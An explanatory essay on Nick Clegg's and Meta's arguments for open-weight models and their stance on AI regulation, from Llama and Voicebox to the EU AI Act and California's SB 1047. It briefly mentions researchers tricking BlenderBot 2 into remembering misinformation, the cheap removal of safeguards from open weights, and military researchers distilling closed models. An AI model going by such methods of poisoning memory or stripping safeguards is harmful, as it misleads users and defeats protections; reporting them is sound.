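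Outsiders also need the weights to study how a model works internally and to try out new safety methods on it. NTIA found that open models let universities, non-profit groups and individuals do this research, and that Llama 2 had supported work on training models from human feedback. This is good evidence for part of Clegg's claim. Open weights help people learn how to make models safer, though this knowledge cannot fix the copies already in circulation.

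### Competition

In April 2024 Clegg told an audience at Meta's London offices that a world in which a few rich Californian companies kept AI in their "clammy hands" was "not going to stick" (City AM, *Meta president Nick Clegg says AI can’t be kept…*). Only a handful of companies could afford to build foundation models. If those companies also controlled all access, everybody else would have to build on their terms. With an open-weight model, a small firm can adapt an existing model instead of building its own. NTIA agreed that open weights shift control of the market away from a few large developers.

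Meta was itself one of those rich Californian companies, and its licence protected its position. A small firm could build a product on Llama 2 but could not use it to improve a rival language model. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told Robison that Meta wanted to become "the default provider" and that a capable free model made it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. Lower prices help customers whatever Meta's motive, but do not give them any say over the next model.

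Clegg's own examples show how a company can keep control of open technology. He told Chatham House that "Open-source always wins out" and cited Linux's victory over Microsoft. Later in the conversation, he described Apple's and Google's phone operating systems as the only two "chokepoints in the modern internet". Google's system, Android, is built on Linux, but Google kept its power through the app store and the services around the open code. Meta's equivalent advantage was the cost of training. Meta alone could decide whether to make a Llama 3, even though anyone could adapt Llama 2.

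### Data, national control and Meta's own interest

Customers who use a proprietary model normally send their questions and documents through computers that the developer controls or rents. Those who run Llama on their own machines send nothing to Meta. Clegg said this gave people "complete sovereignty", and he thought it especially useful to governments with sensitive work in health, intelligence or defence. He told Chatham House that versions of Llama had been downloaded around 350 million times. He thought it would be "mad" for Britain not to support open release, because it was not going to produce foundation models at the pace of the leading companies.

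NTIA confirmed that running open models on their own machines helps users protect confidential data. It also pointed out that developers cannot watch for misuse on machines they have no access to.

In September 2024 Clegg was in London recommending Llama as a route to national sovereignty. A government that downloads a model can keep using that version even if Meta changes its policy or goes out of business, which no subscription can offer. But it still depends on Meta for improvements, and Meta can set new terms. The Open Source Initiative objected in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that newer Llama licences excluded people in the European Union. In Llama 3.2, released the same month as Clegg's visit, the exclusion applied to the models that handled images as well as text.

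Clegg was open about what Meta stood to gain. "We're not a charity," he told NPR in July 2023. He expected outside developers to improve on Llama and Meta to use their improvements in its own products. At Chatham House, he said that most rivals charged for access to their models, which he considered legitimate. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, could afford not to, he said, because such sales were not crucial to its business.

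Meta's commercial interest in open release explains why it would spend billions on its models and then give them away. But relying on that interest made open release depend on Meta's circumstances. If Meta came to want income from its models, or thought rivals were gaining more from Llama than it was, the commercial reason would disappear, however good the public arguments were.

### Voicebox

Meta had declined to release another model a month before Llama 2. On 16 June 2023 it announced Voicebox, which generates speech in six languages and can match the style of a voice from a two-second sample. Meta said in *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) that it was withholding the model and its code "because of the potential risks of misuse". It published a research paper and audio samples, and described a second program that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech.

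Meta's decision not to release Voicebox is hard to reconcile with Clegg's safety argument. If thousands of outside testers make a model safer, they could have done the same for Voicebox. Meta also had a detector for Voicebox's output that it called "highly effective", and had no equivalent for Llama's text, but it still judged that the danger of release outweighed the benefits. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, repeated that judgement at the London event in April 2024.

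How directly each model leads to harm explains the difference better than general ability does, since Llama 2 could do many more things than Voicebox. A convincing copy of someone's voice gives a fraudster most of what a fake phone call needs, whereas a language model's text is only one of several things a fraud requires and has many more honest uses. But this is a matter of degree, since the fraudulent message that worried two senators in 2023, written as if from a son in need of money, is much the same crime as the fake call.

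Clegg accepted that some models should stay closed, but he did not give a threshold. He told NPR that extremely powerful future models should be kept "under lock and key", and that governments, not the industry, should decide whether it was safe to release superintelligent ones. Meta decided case by case whether to release anything less powerful than that, including Voicebox.

### The US government's study of open weights

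The NTIA study came closer to a general rule. President Joe Biden ordered it in October 2023, and the agency received 332 public comments before reporting in July 2024. The agency considered *marginal* risk, meaning the danger open weights add beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. If anyone could find the same dangerous information in a library, a model that repeated it would add little risk. The agency also compared future releases with the open models already released, since no government could recall those.

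On this test, the evidence in 2024 favoured Clegg more than Hall. NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. It also noted that building a weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information. The extra risk from cyber attacks was unclear, though criminals might already have used Llama 2 to help steal login details. The clearest harm came from image models, which people were using to make sexual images of real people and of children. Closed services could block such requests more easily.

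NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights or ruling out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, track how long open models took to match the best closed ones, and be ready to act.

The study supported Meta's freedom to release the models of that time, but it identified a weakness in any policy of waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models after their release, so proof that a model is too dangerous to publish might come only after people have it. Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives some warning because a dangerous ability will usually appear first in a closed model. Governments can use that time only if they test the closed models and have the power to act on the results.

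### Llama in Chinese and American defence work

NTIA had also warned that foreign armed forces could use American open models, and on 1 November 2024 Reuters published evidence that some were trying. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion weights into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and informing military decisions, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command. A separate paper described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

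Llama's terms prohibited military use. Meta said the army's use was unauthorised, but it had few means of enforcing the terms. Meta also doubted that ChatBIT was significant. Pineau pointed out that the researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogues, "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of word fragments in a normal training run. That comparison understates Llama's contribution, because Meta had already done the expensive general training, and adapting a finished model to a speciality takes far less data. The model's age and the lack of any sign that the army had put ChatBIT into service were better reasons for doubt.

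Three days later Clegg announced that Meta was making Llama available to American defence and national security agencies. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security* (Clegg, 2024) lists 14 companies that would help, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. One of them, Scale AI, was adapting Llama for tasks such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Clegg did not mention that Llama's terms had ruled out military work.

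Clegg argued in the post that one open standard for AI would probably spread around the world, as Linux and Android had, "whether the United States engages or not". China was investing heavily in its own open models, and Clegg wanted the standard to come from America, with democratic values and safeguards built in.

The announcement looked like a response to Reuters, but Meyer doubted that Meta could have assembled so many partners in a couple of days. Permitting American military use was consistent with banning Chinese military use. Until November, Meta's ban had mainly restrained the American side, which Meta preferred, because contractors with lawyers had reason to obey it and Chinese researchers had ignored it. Lifting the ban for the United States removed that disadvantage without giving China anything new.

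Meta's claims about Llama's usefulness are harder to reconcile. It told Reuters that China's use of "a single, and outdated, version" of Llama was irrelevant, while Clegg was saying that Llama could strengthen American security. Both could be true if the Americans used newer versions, but Meta published the weights of those too. Meta's better defence was that China had good models of its own and would lose little without Llama. If so, Llama gave the United States no special military advantage, and the argument for openness rested on the less certain benefits of setting a world standard. Clegg also did not explain how a model's American origin would preserve democratic values once others could retrain it, though NTIA had cautioned that this was "not a given".

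Keeping weights private does not fully solve the problem either. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* describes a later Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Military researchers had used answers from closed OpenAI and Anthropic models to train smaller ones, a technique called distillation. In one case, a unit that could not put classified material into a commercial service used GPT-3.5 to write summaries of software code, then trained a domestic model on them. A distilled model gains only some of the original's abilities, and the developer of a closed model can cut off users it detects. Keeping weights private therefore makes copying slower and less complete, a real benefit but a smaller one than Llama's critics in Congress hoped for.

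### Meta's retreat and partial return

Zuckerberg changed Meta's position after Clegg left. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open source'*, Nolan (2025) read this as a sign that Meta might scale back open release. Zuckerberg's statement was consistent with Clegg's remark about lock and key, but not with Clegg's view that governments should make the decision.

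Meta has released only some of its leading 2026 models, the Muse series, openly. In August it openly released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion weights (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). When the larger Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In October Meta launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept it proprietary. Alexandr Wang, who speaks for the company on AI, cited security and performance as the reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

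On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion weights but uses 42 billion of them, about 5%, at each step. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it can run on Apple desktop computers, so Clegg's argument about data and control still applies to anyone who can afford the equipment. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2, which Meta had already replaced with 1.3. According to Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training and said it had met the thresholds of an internal risk framework.

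Meta now has something closer to the rule that was missing in the Voicebox case. It publishes smaller or older models that pass its own risk test and withholds its best one. This gives Meta time to find problems in a model before releasing it, which cannot be undone. It also protects whatever Meta hopes to earn from Muse Wonder, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the caution is about safety.

While Meta hesitated, Chinese developers took the lead in open weights. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimated that without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. He judged that the two releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models, leaving the American ones "behind but relevant". Clegg's warning about Chinese competition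 has therefore held up well, and American companies still use his argument. In August, Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter calling on the United States to lead in open-weight AI for the sake of competition and its own technological position.

China's lead also changes the safety argument, because Meta prevents less harm by withholding a model if other developers have already made strong ones available. But the models people can download in late 2026 are far more capable than those NTIA studied, so its finding about weapons is no longer enough to show whether they are safe. NTIA also warned that releasing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist.

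## What AI regulation Clegg supported and opposed

Clegg thought governments should decide whether a superintelligent model was safe to release, but no such model existed. For existing models, he used "regulation" to mean companies disclosing information about their own systems, voluntary commitments, shared industry technical standards, or binding law. At Meta he promoted the first three for AI. When he or the company discussed particular binding laws, they mostly objected to them.

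### Disclosure

In his July 2023 *Financial Times* article, Clegg asked AI developers to explain their systems to the public and offered Meta's 22 system cards as an example. He also wanted outsiders to do more stress-testing. Social Media Today quotes his example of BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot. Researchers had tricked it into remembering misinformation, but its successor was more resistant.

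The cards list the signals Meta's software uses to rank posts. Platformer's *Meta's Nick Clegg on how AI is reshaping the feed* reported that Instagram's signals included predictions of whether someone would spend more than 15 seconds in a session and how long they would look at the next two posts. Meta was fairly candid, then, that Instagram ranks posts partly by how long it expects them to keep people in the app.

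The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, objected that the system cards did not explain how Meta weighted the signals. Two feeds that use the same signals will look very different if one counts the chance of a comment nine times as heavily as the chance that a user finds a post worthwhile, and the other does the reverse. Meta had written in a technical paper that a system card should follow a real input through the system step by step, but the published cards did not.

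Mozilla also noted that the cards came out shortly before the EU's Digital Services Act would require large platforms to tell users the main factors in their recommendations. Meta would soon have had to publish some of this information anyway. The cards also did not cover language models. Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the training data only in general terms, as a mix of publicly available sources.

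### Voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023, Meta joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI in making commitments at the White House. The companies promised to test their models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, let third parties report flaws, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and publish their models' capabilities and limits.

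In the White House's text, the commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so those commitments did not cover it. The commitment to keep weights secure covered "proprietary and unreleased" ones, so Meta could still publish its own. Meta could therefore meet the commitments with little change to how it released models, and no regulator checked whether it did.

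At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds. Meta published its framework in February 2025, a month after Clegg announced his departure.

A separate agreement addressed the 2024 elections, Clegg's most immediate concern. PBS (2024) reported that Meta and 19 other companies had agreed at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February to take "reasonable precautions" against deceptive AI content. The agreement, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024), covers convincing fakes of candidates, election officials and other important figures, and false information about how to vote. A fabricated photograph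 of a riot with no recognisable politician in it might not be covered.

The companies committed to eight steps, including assessing their models for this kind of abuse, trying to detect fakes on their platforms and telling the public how they dealt with them. Most were promises to try ("working toward", "seeking to"), and the commitments ran only through 2024. The companies also acknowledged that no combination of technical methods could fully remove the risk. The Brussels think tank Bruegel welcomed the commitments but called them only a start in *Tech firms’ promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024).

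### Shared standards for labelling images

Ten days before the Munich accord, Clegg announced that Meta would label images made with other companies' AI tools on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, as it already did with images made with its own. Software can't reliably recognise images from every generator by looking at the picture alone, so the companies needed to agree on signals that each could add to its images and the others could read.

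Meta (2024) described three kinds of marker: visible marks on the picture, metadata and invisible watermarks. Metadata is text stored in the image file alongside the picture. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains a metadata field for recording where an image came from, and Meta's generator fills it with "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Facebook's software can read that entry when someone uploads the file and add a label. An invisible watermark is a pattern of changes to the picture that are too faint to see but can be detected by software designed to look for them.

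Each marker fails in a different way. People can crop out a visible mark, and a screenshot doesn't keep the metadata. Even an honest user could lose the metadata, because uploading a picture to Facebook or another social platform was, as IPTC pointed out, one of the main ways of stripping it. A watermark survives copying better, but editing can damage it. If a separate program adds the watermark after an open model has made the picture, the user can delete that program. Meta was working on Stable Signature, a method that trains some kinds of image generator to produce the watermark as part of the picture.

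Meta could not yet read other companies' signals in audio or video. It required users to disclose realistic AI-generated audio and video and said it might penalise those who did not, though people trying to deceive voters would be unlikely to comply. Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist, said detectors of AI images were "easily evadable" (University of Maryland's *Facebook and Instagram to Label all Fake AI Images*). Clegg told Good Morning America that the labels would not be a "perfect solution".

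In 2024, photographers complained that Meta's system was also labeling real photographs "Made with AI" after minor retouching, because editing software had written the same kind of metadata into the file. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July. The labels are useful for pictures whose makers don't mind disclosing that they used AI, but a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is real.

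### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, mainly regulated AI systems according to their use. Software for screening job applicants would face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. A language model fits this scheme badly because the same model can screen applicants and filter spam.

The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must also test such a model for serious risks, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. Open models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not from the duties for systemic risk.

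Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training data. The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion fragments, which gives about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, a twelfth of the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1, released a year later, had 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments. Its total was about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold, so the strictest rules applied to Meta's best free model.

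Clegg objected that legislators had added these rules to a law designed for something else. Constantin reports him saying in 2026 that they should have paused after ChatGPT came out to ask whether they needed a different law, and that he had warned members of the European Parliament at the time. He compared the process to "building a plane while it's flying" and called the result a "dog's dinner" that could put European AI companies at a disadvantage. In June 2023, LeCun joined more than 150 executives, most of them European, in an open letter arguing that the Parliament's draft would burden foundation models regardless of how they were used.

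Clegg's account of the history is broadly right, but member states were already drafting provisions on "general purpose AI" before ChatGPT came out. Supporters of the rules also had a good reason to regulate models as well as their uses. A small firm that builds a product on Llama did not train the model and may be unable to find or fix its faults. If the law placed every duty on that firm, the company best able to fix the model would have no duties. This argument is strongest for the kind of market Clegg wanted, where thousands of businesses adapt a few free models.

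The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for new general-purpose AI models began to apply a year later, after Clegg had left Meta.

### Training on Europeans' posts

In spring 2024 Meta told European users that from 26 June it would train its AI on their public posts. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Meta relied on "legitimate interests", which allows a company to use data without consent if it can show that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its reasons. Users could object by filling in a form.

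noyb, a campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to regulators in 11 countries. It argued that Meta should ask people to opt in, and that people could not effectively withdraw their data once a model had learned from it. This second problem is real, since a model's weights contain no single entry for Meta to delete. On 14 June the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, announced that Meta had agreed to pause.

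Clegg made the company's case at Chatham House in September. He said that without European data, Europe would end up "using hand me down AI models from California" that did not understand its languages, history or landmarks. He wanted only public data, "nothing spooky", and thought Britain, which still had much the same privacy law as the EU, could take "a more nimble approach". That month, after discussions with the British regulator, Meta announced that it would resume AI training in the UK.

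Zuckerberg and other executives published an open letter on 19 September complaining that European decisions on AI had become fragmented and unpredictable. Meyer (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation*, reported that even Schrems agreed on the need for consistency, though that did not mean he agreed that Meta could use the posts.

Clegg overstated the dispute when he said the EU appeared to have forbidden training on European data. Regulators had asked Meta to wait before using its own users' posts without their permission. Meta could have asked for that permission, and the web, books and archives also contain a great deal of European text. But he was right that asking permission would have produced less data, and a model can probably learn things about everyday speech from posts that it can't learn from newspapers.

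Meta largely won. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that legitimate interests could justify training in some cases. A court in Cologne later refused a consumer group's request for an urgent order against Meta, and on 27 May 2025, after a pause of a little over eleven months, the company began training on adults' public posts. It gave users clearer notices and an easier way to object, but did not ask for their consent.

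Clegg has since made a similar argument about copyright in Britain. In City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'*, he calls siding with publishers and musicians "a perfectly logical decision" for a government, but says a country that does so will never attract developers of foundation models. He also blames expensive energy, so it is hard to say how much of the problem is due to copyright.

### California's SB 1047

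SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic harm, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down copies of the model under their control. They would also have to take reasonable care that the model did not enable mass casualties or comparable disasters. The state's attorney general could sue developers that did not comply.

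Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, set out the company's objections in a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill. He argued that the bill would discourage open release by making developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and that it relied on safety standards that did not yet exist. Wiener replied that the bill would apply only to the largest developers and would require them to do testing they had already promised.

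By the estimate above, training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 38% of the operations that would bring a model under SB 1047, so the bill would have covered none of the models Meta had released. Meta's concern about later models was still reasonable. Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty to exclude copies the developer no longer controlled, but the duty of care extended to many altered versions. Since people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, a developer of open weights would have had to consider what the model could do without them, a risk that Wiener's side thought the bill should cover.

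According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version of California's SB 1047 in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill. Newsom objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Meta called SB 53 a positive step.

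### Support in general, objections in particular

Critics often say that technology companies welcome regulation in principle but oppose it once it is drafted, and much in Clegg's record supports this criticism. In his January 2024 note from Davos, he called it "vital" for governments to set common standards, but the only government framework he named was the White House's voluntary commitments. The AI measures he promoted let Meta decide how much to do, and none carried a legal penalty.

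The defence of Meta is that it objected to how particular rules were drafted, and each case gives this some support. The AI Act's approach changed partway through the legislative process. European regulators eventually accepted that Meta's legal basis could be valid. SB 1047 had critics with no stake in Meta, and the company's response to SB 53 suggests it could accept a law requiring disclosure. Clegg also sometimes asked for specific legislation. At Chatham House he wanted any age limit on social media to work through the app stores, but that would have put much of the work on Apple and Google, and it had nothing to do with AI.

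Meta objected most strongly to laws that would let someone outside the company decide whether it had done enough to make a model safe or whether it could use people's data, but it did not oppose every binding rule.

Lobbying records show how much better industry's access was than that of its critics, but not what Meta asked for or which clauses it changed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, 84 of them with industry. *Paying for Power* (The Reform Compass, 2026) reports that six companies, including Meta, had 307 lobbyists working for them in Washington in the first quarter of 2026.

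### Meta's policy under Kaplan

Kaplan made the company's opposition more open. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general models comply with the AI Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that signed could expect more legal certainty and fewer inspections than those that did not. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Kaplan refused to sign because the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". OpenAI had said it would sign, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic later signed.

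Under Clegg, Meta had signed the voluntary agreements from the White House, Seoul and Munich. Unlike those agreements, the European code would be used by a regulator to judge compliance with a law, the AI Act. Meta still had to comply with the Act after Kaplan refused to sign the code, but it gave up an easier way to show compliance in order to avoid commitments it thought the law did not require. Clegg might also have refused to sign, though he probably would not have said, as Kaplan did, that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

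Meta's political spending changed more clearly. The company had been cautious, making small donations through a corporate committee and contributing to inaugurations, according to a *New York Times* report that Common Dreams cites. In 2025 it began funding super PACs, American committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) reports that $65 million went to two of them, one focused on California. Meta also backed a pro-Democratic group in Illinois and a pro-Republican one in Texas. Brian Rice, a Meta vice president, told Quartz that the company was responding to a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" in the states.

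AI companies, mostly Meta and Google, had put more than $20 million into state races by August 2026, according to a campaign group's count in the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Fortune reported in June that groups favouring stricter AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million by groups favouring lighter rules.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Fortune (2026) reported that the leading laboratories would pay for it and that its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. In the version officials developed, the body would test advanced models before wide release. A company worried about a patchwork of state laws might be expected to welcome a single national regulator of this kind.

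Zuckerberg raised concerns about the plan in a call with Trump in August, according to a Politico report described in The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*. A White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the plan, but another source said he had only asked for appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach. Publicly, he said that delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership". He offered Meta's independent board as another check. It would approve the company's safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

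### Clegg's call for baseline standards

At a conference in Amsterdam on 24 September 2026, an interviewer asked Clegg about Zuckerberg's reported objections. Clegg said he had not followed them and no longer spoke for Meta, but he rejected the idea that laboratories could go on "marking your own homework for the next 10, 20 years". He said that leaving them to act voluntarily was "not going to work". He wanted baseline standards for transparency, testing and accountability. He pointed to cancelled data centres in the United States as a sign of the public backlash.

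The *Financial Times* article had already mentioned transparency and testing, and the Davos note had mentioned common standards, but Clegg's view of voluntary action had changed. In 2024 he had used the same phrase to defend Meta, telling Chatham House that the company's reports on harmful content were not just "marking our own homework" because an accountancy firm audited them. By 2026 he thought companies could no longer choose whether to accept outside standards, a departure from the approach he had promoted at Meta.

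His position on testing had changed less. He said the standards need not include tests before release, although Meta and the other companies had promised such tests for their most powerful models at the White House in 2023. If a company releases a model's weights openly, it cannot recall them after a failed test. He also still criticized the AI Act, the main binding law of this kind, and complained that 27 national privacy authorities, and 17 in Germany alone, were applying the GDPR to a technology it was not written for. He did not say who should run the tests he wanted, or what should happen to a company whose model failed one.
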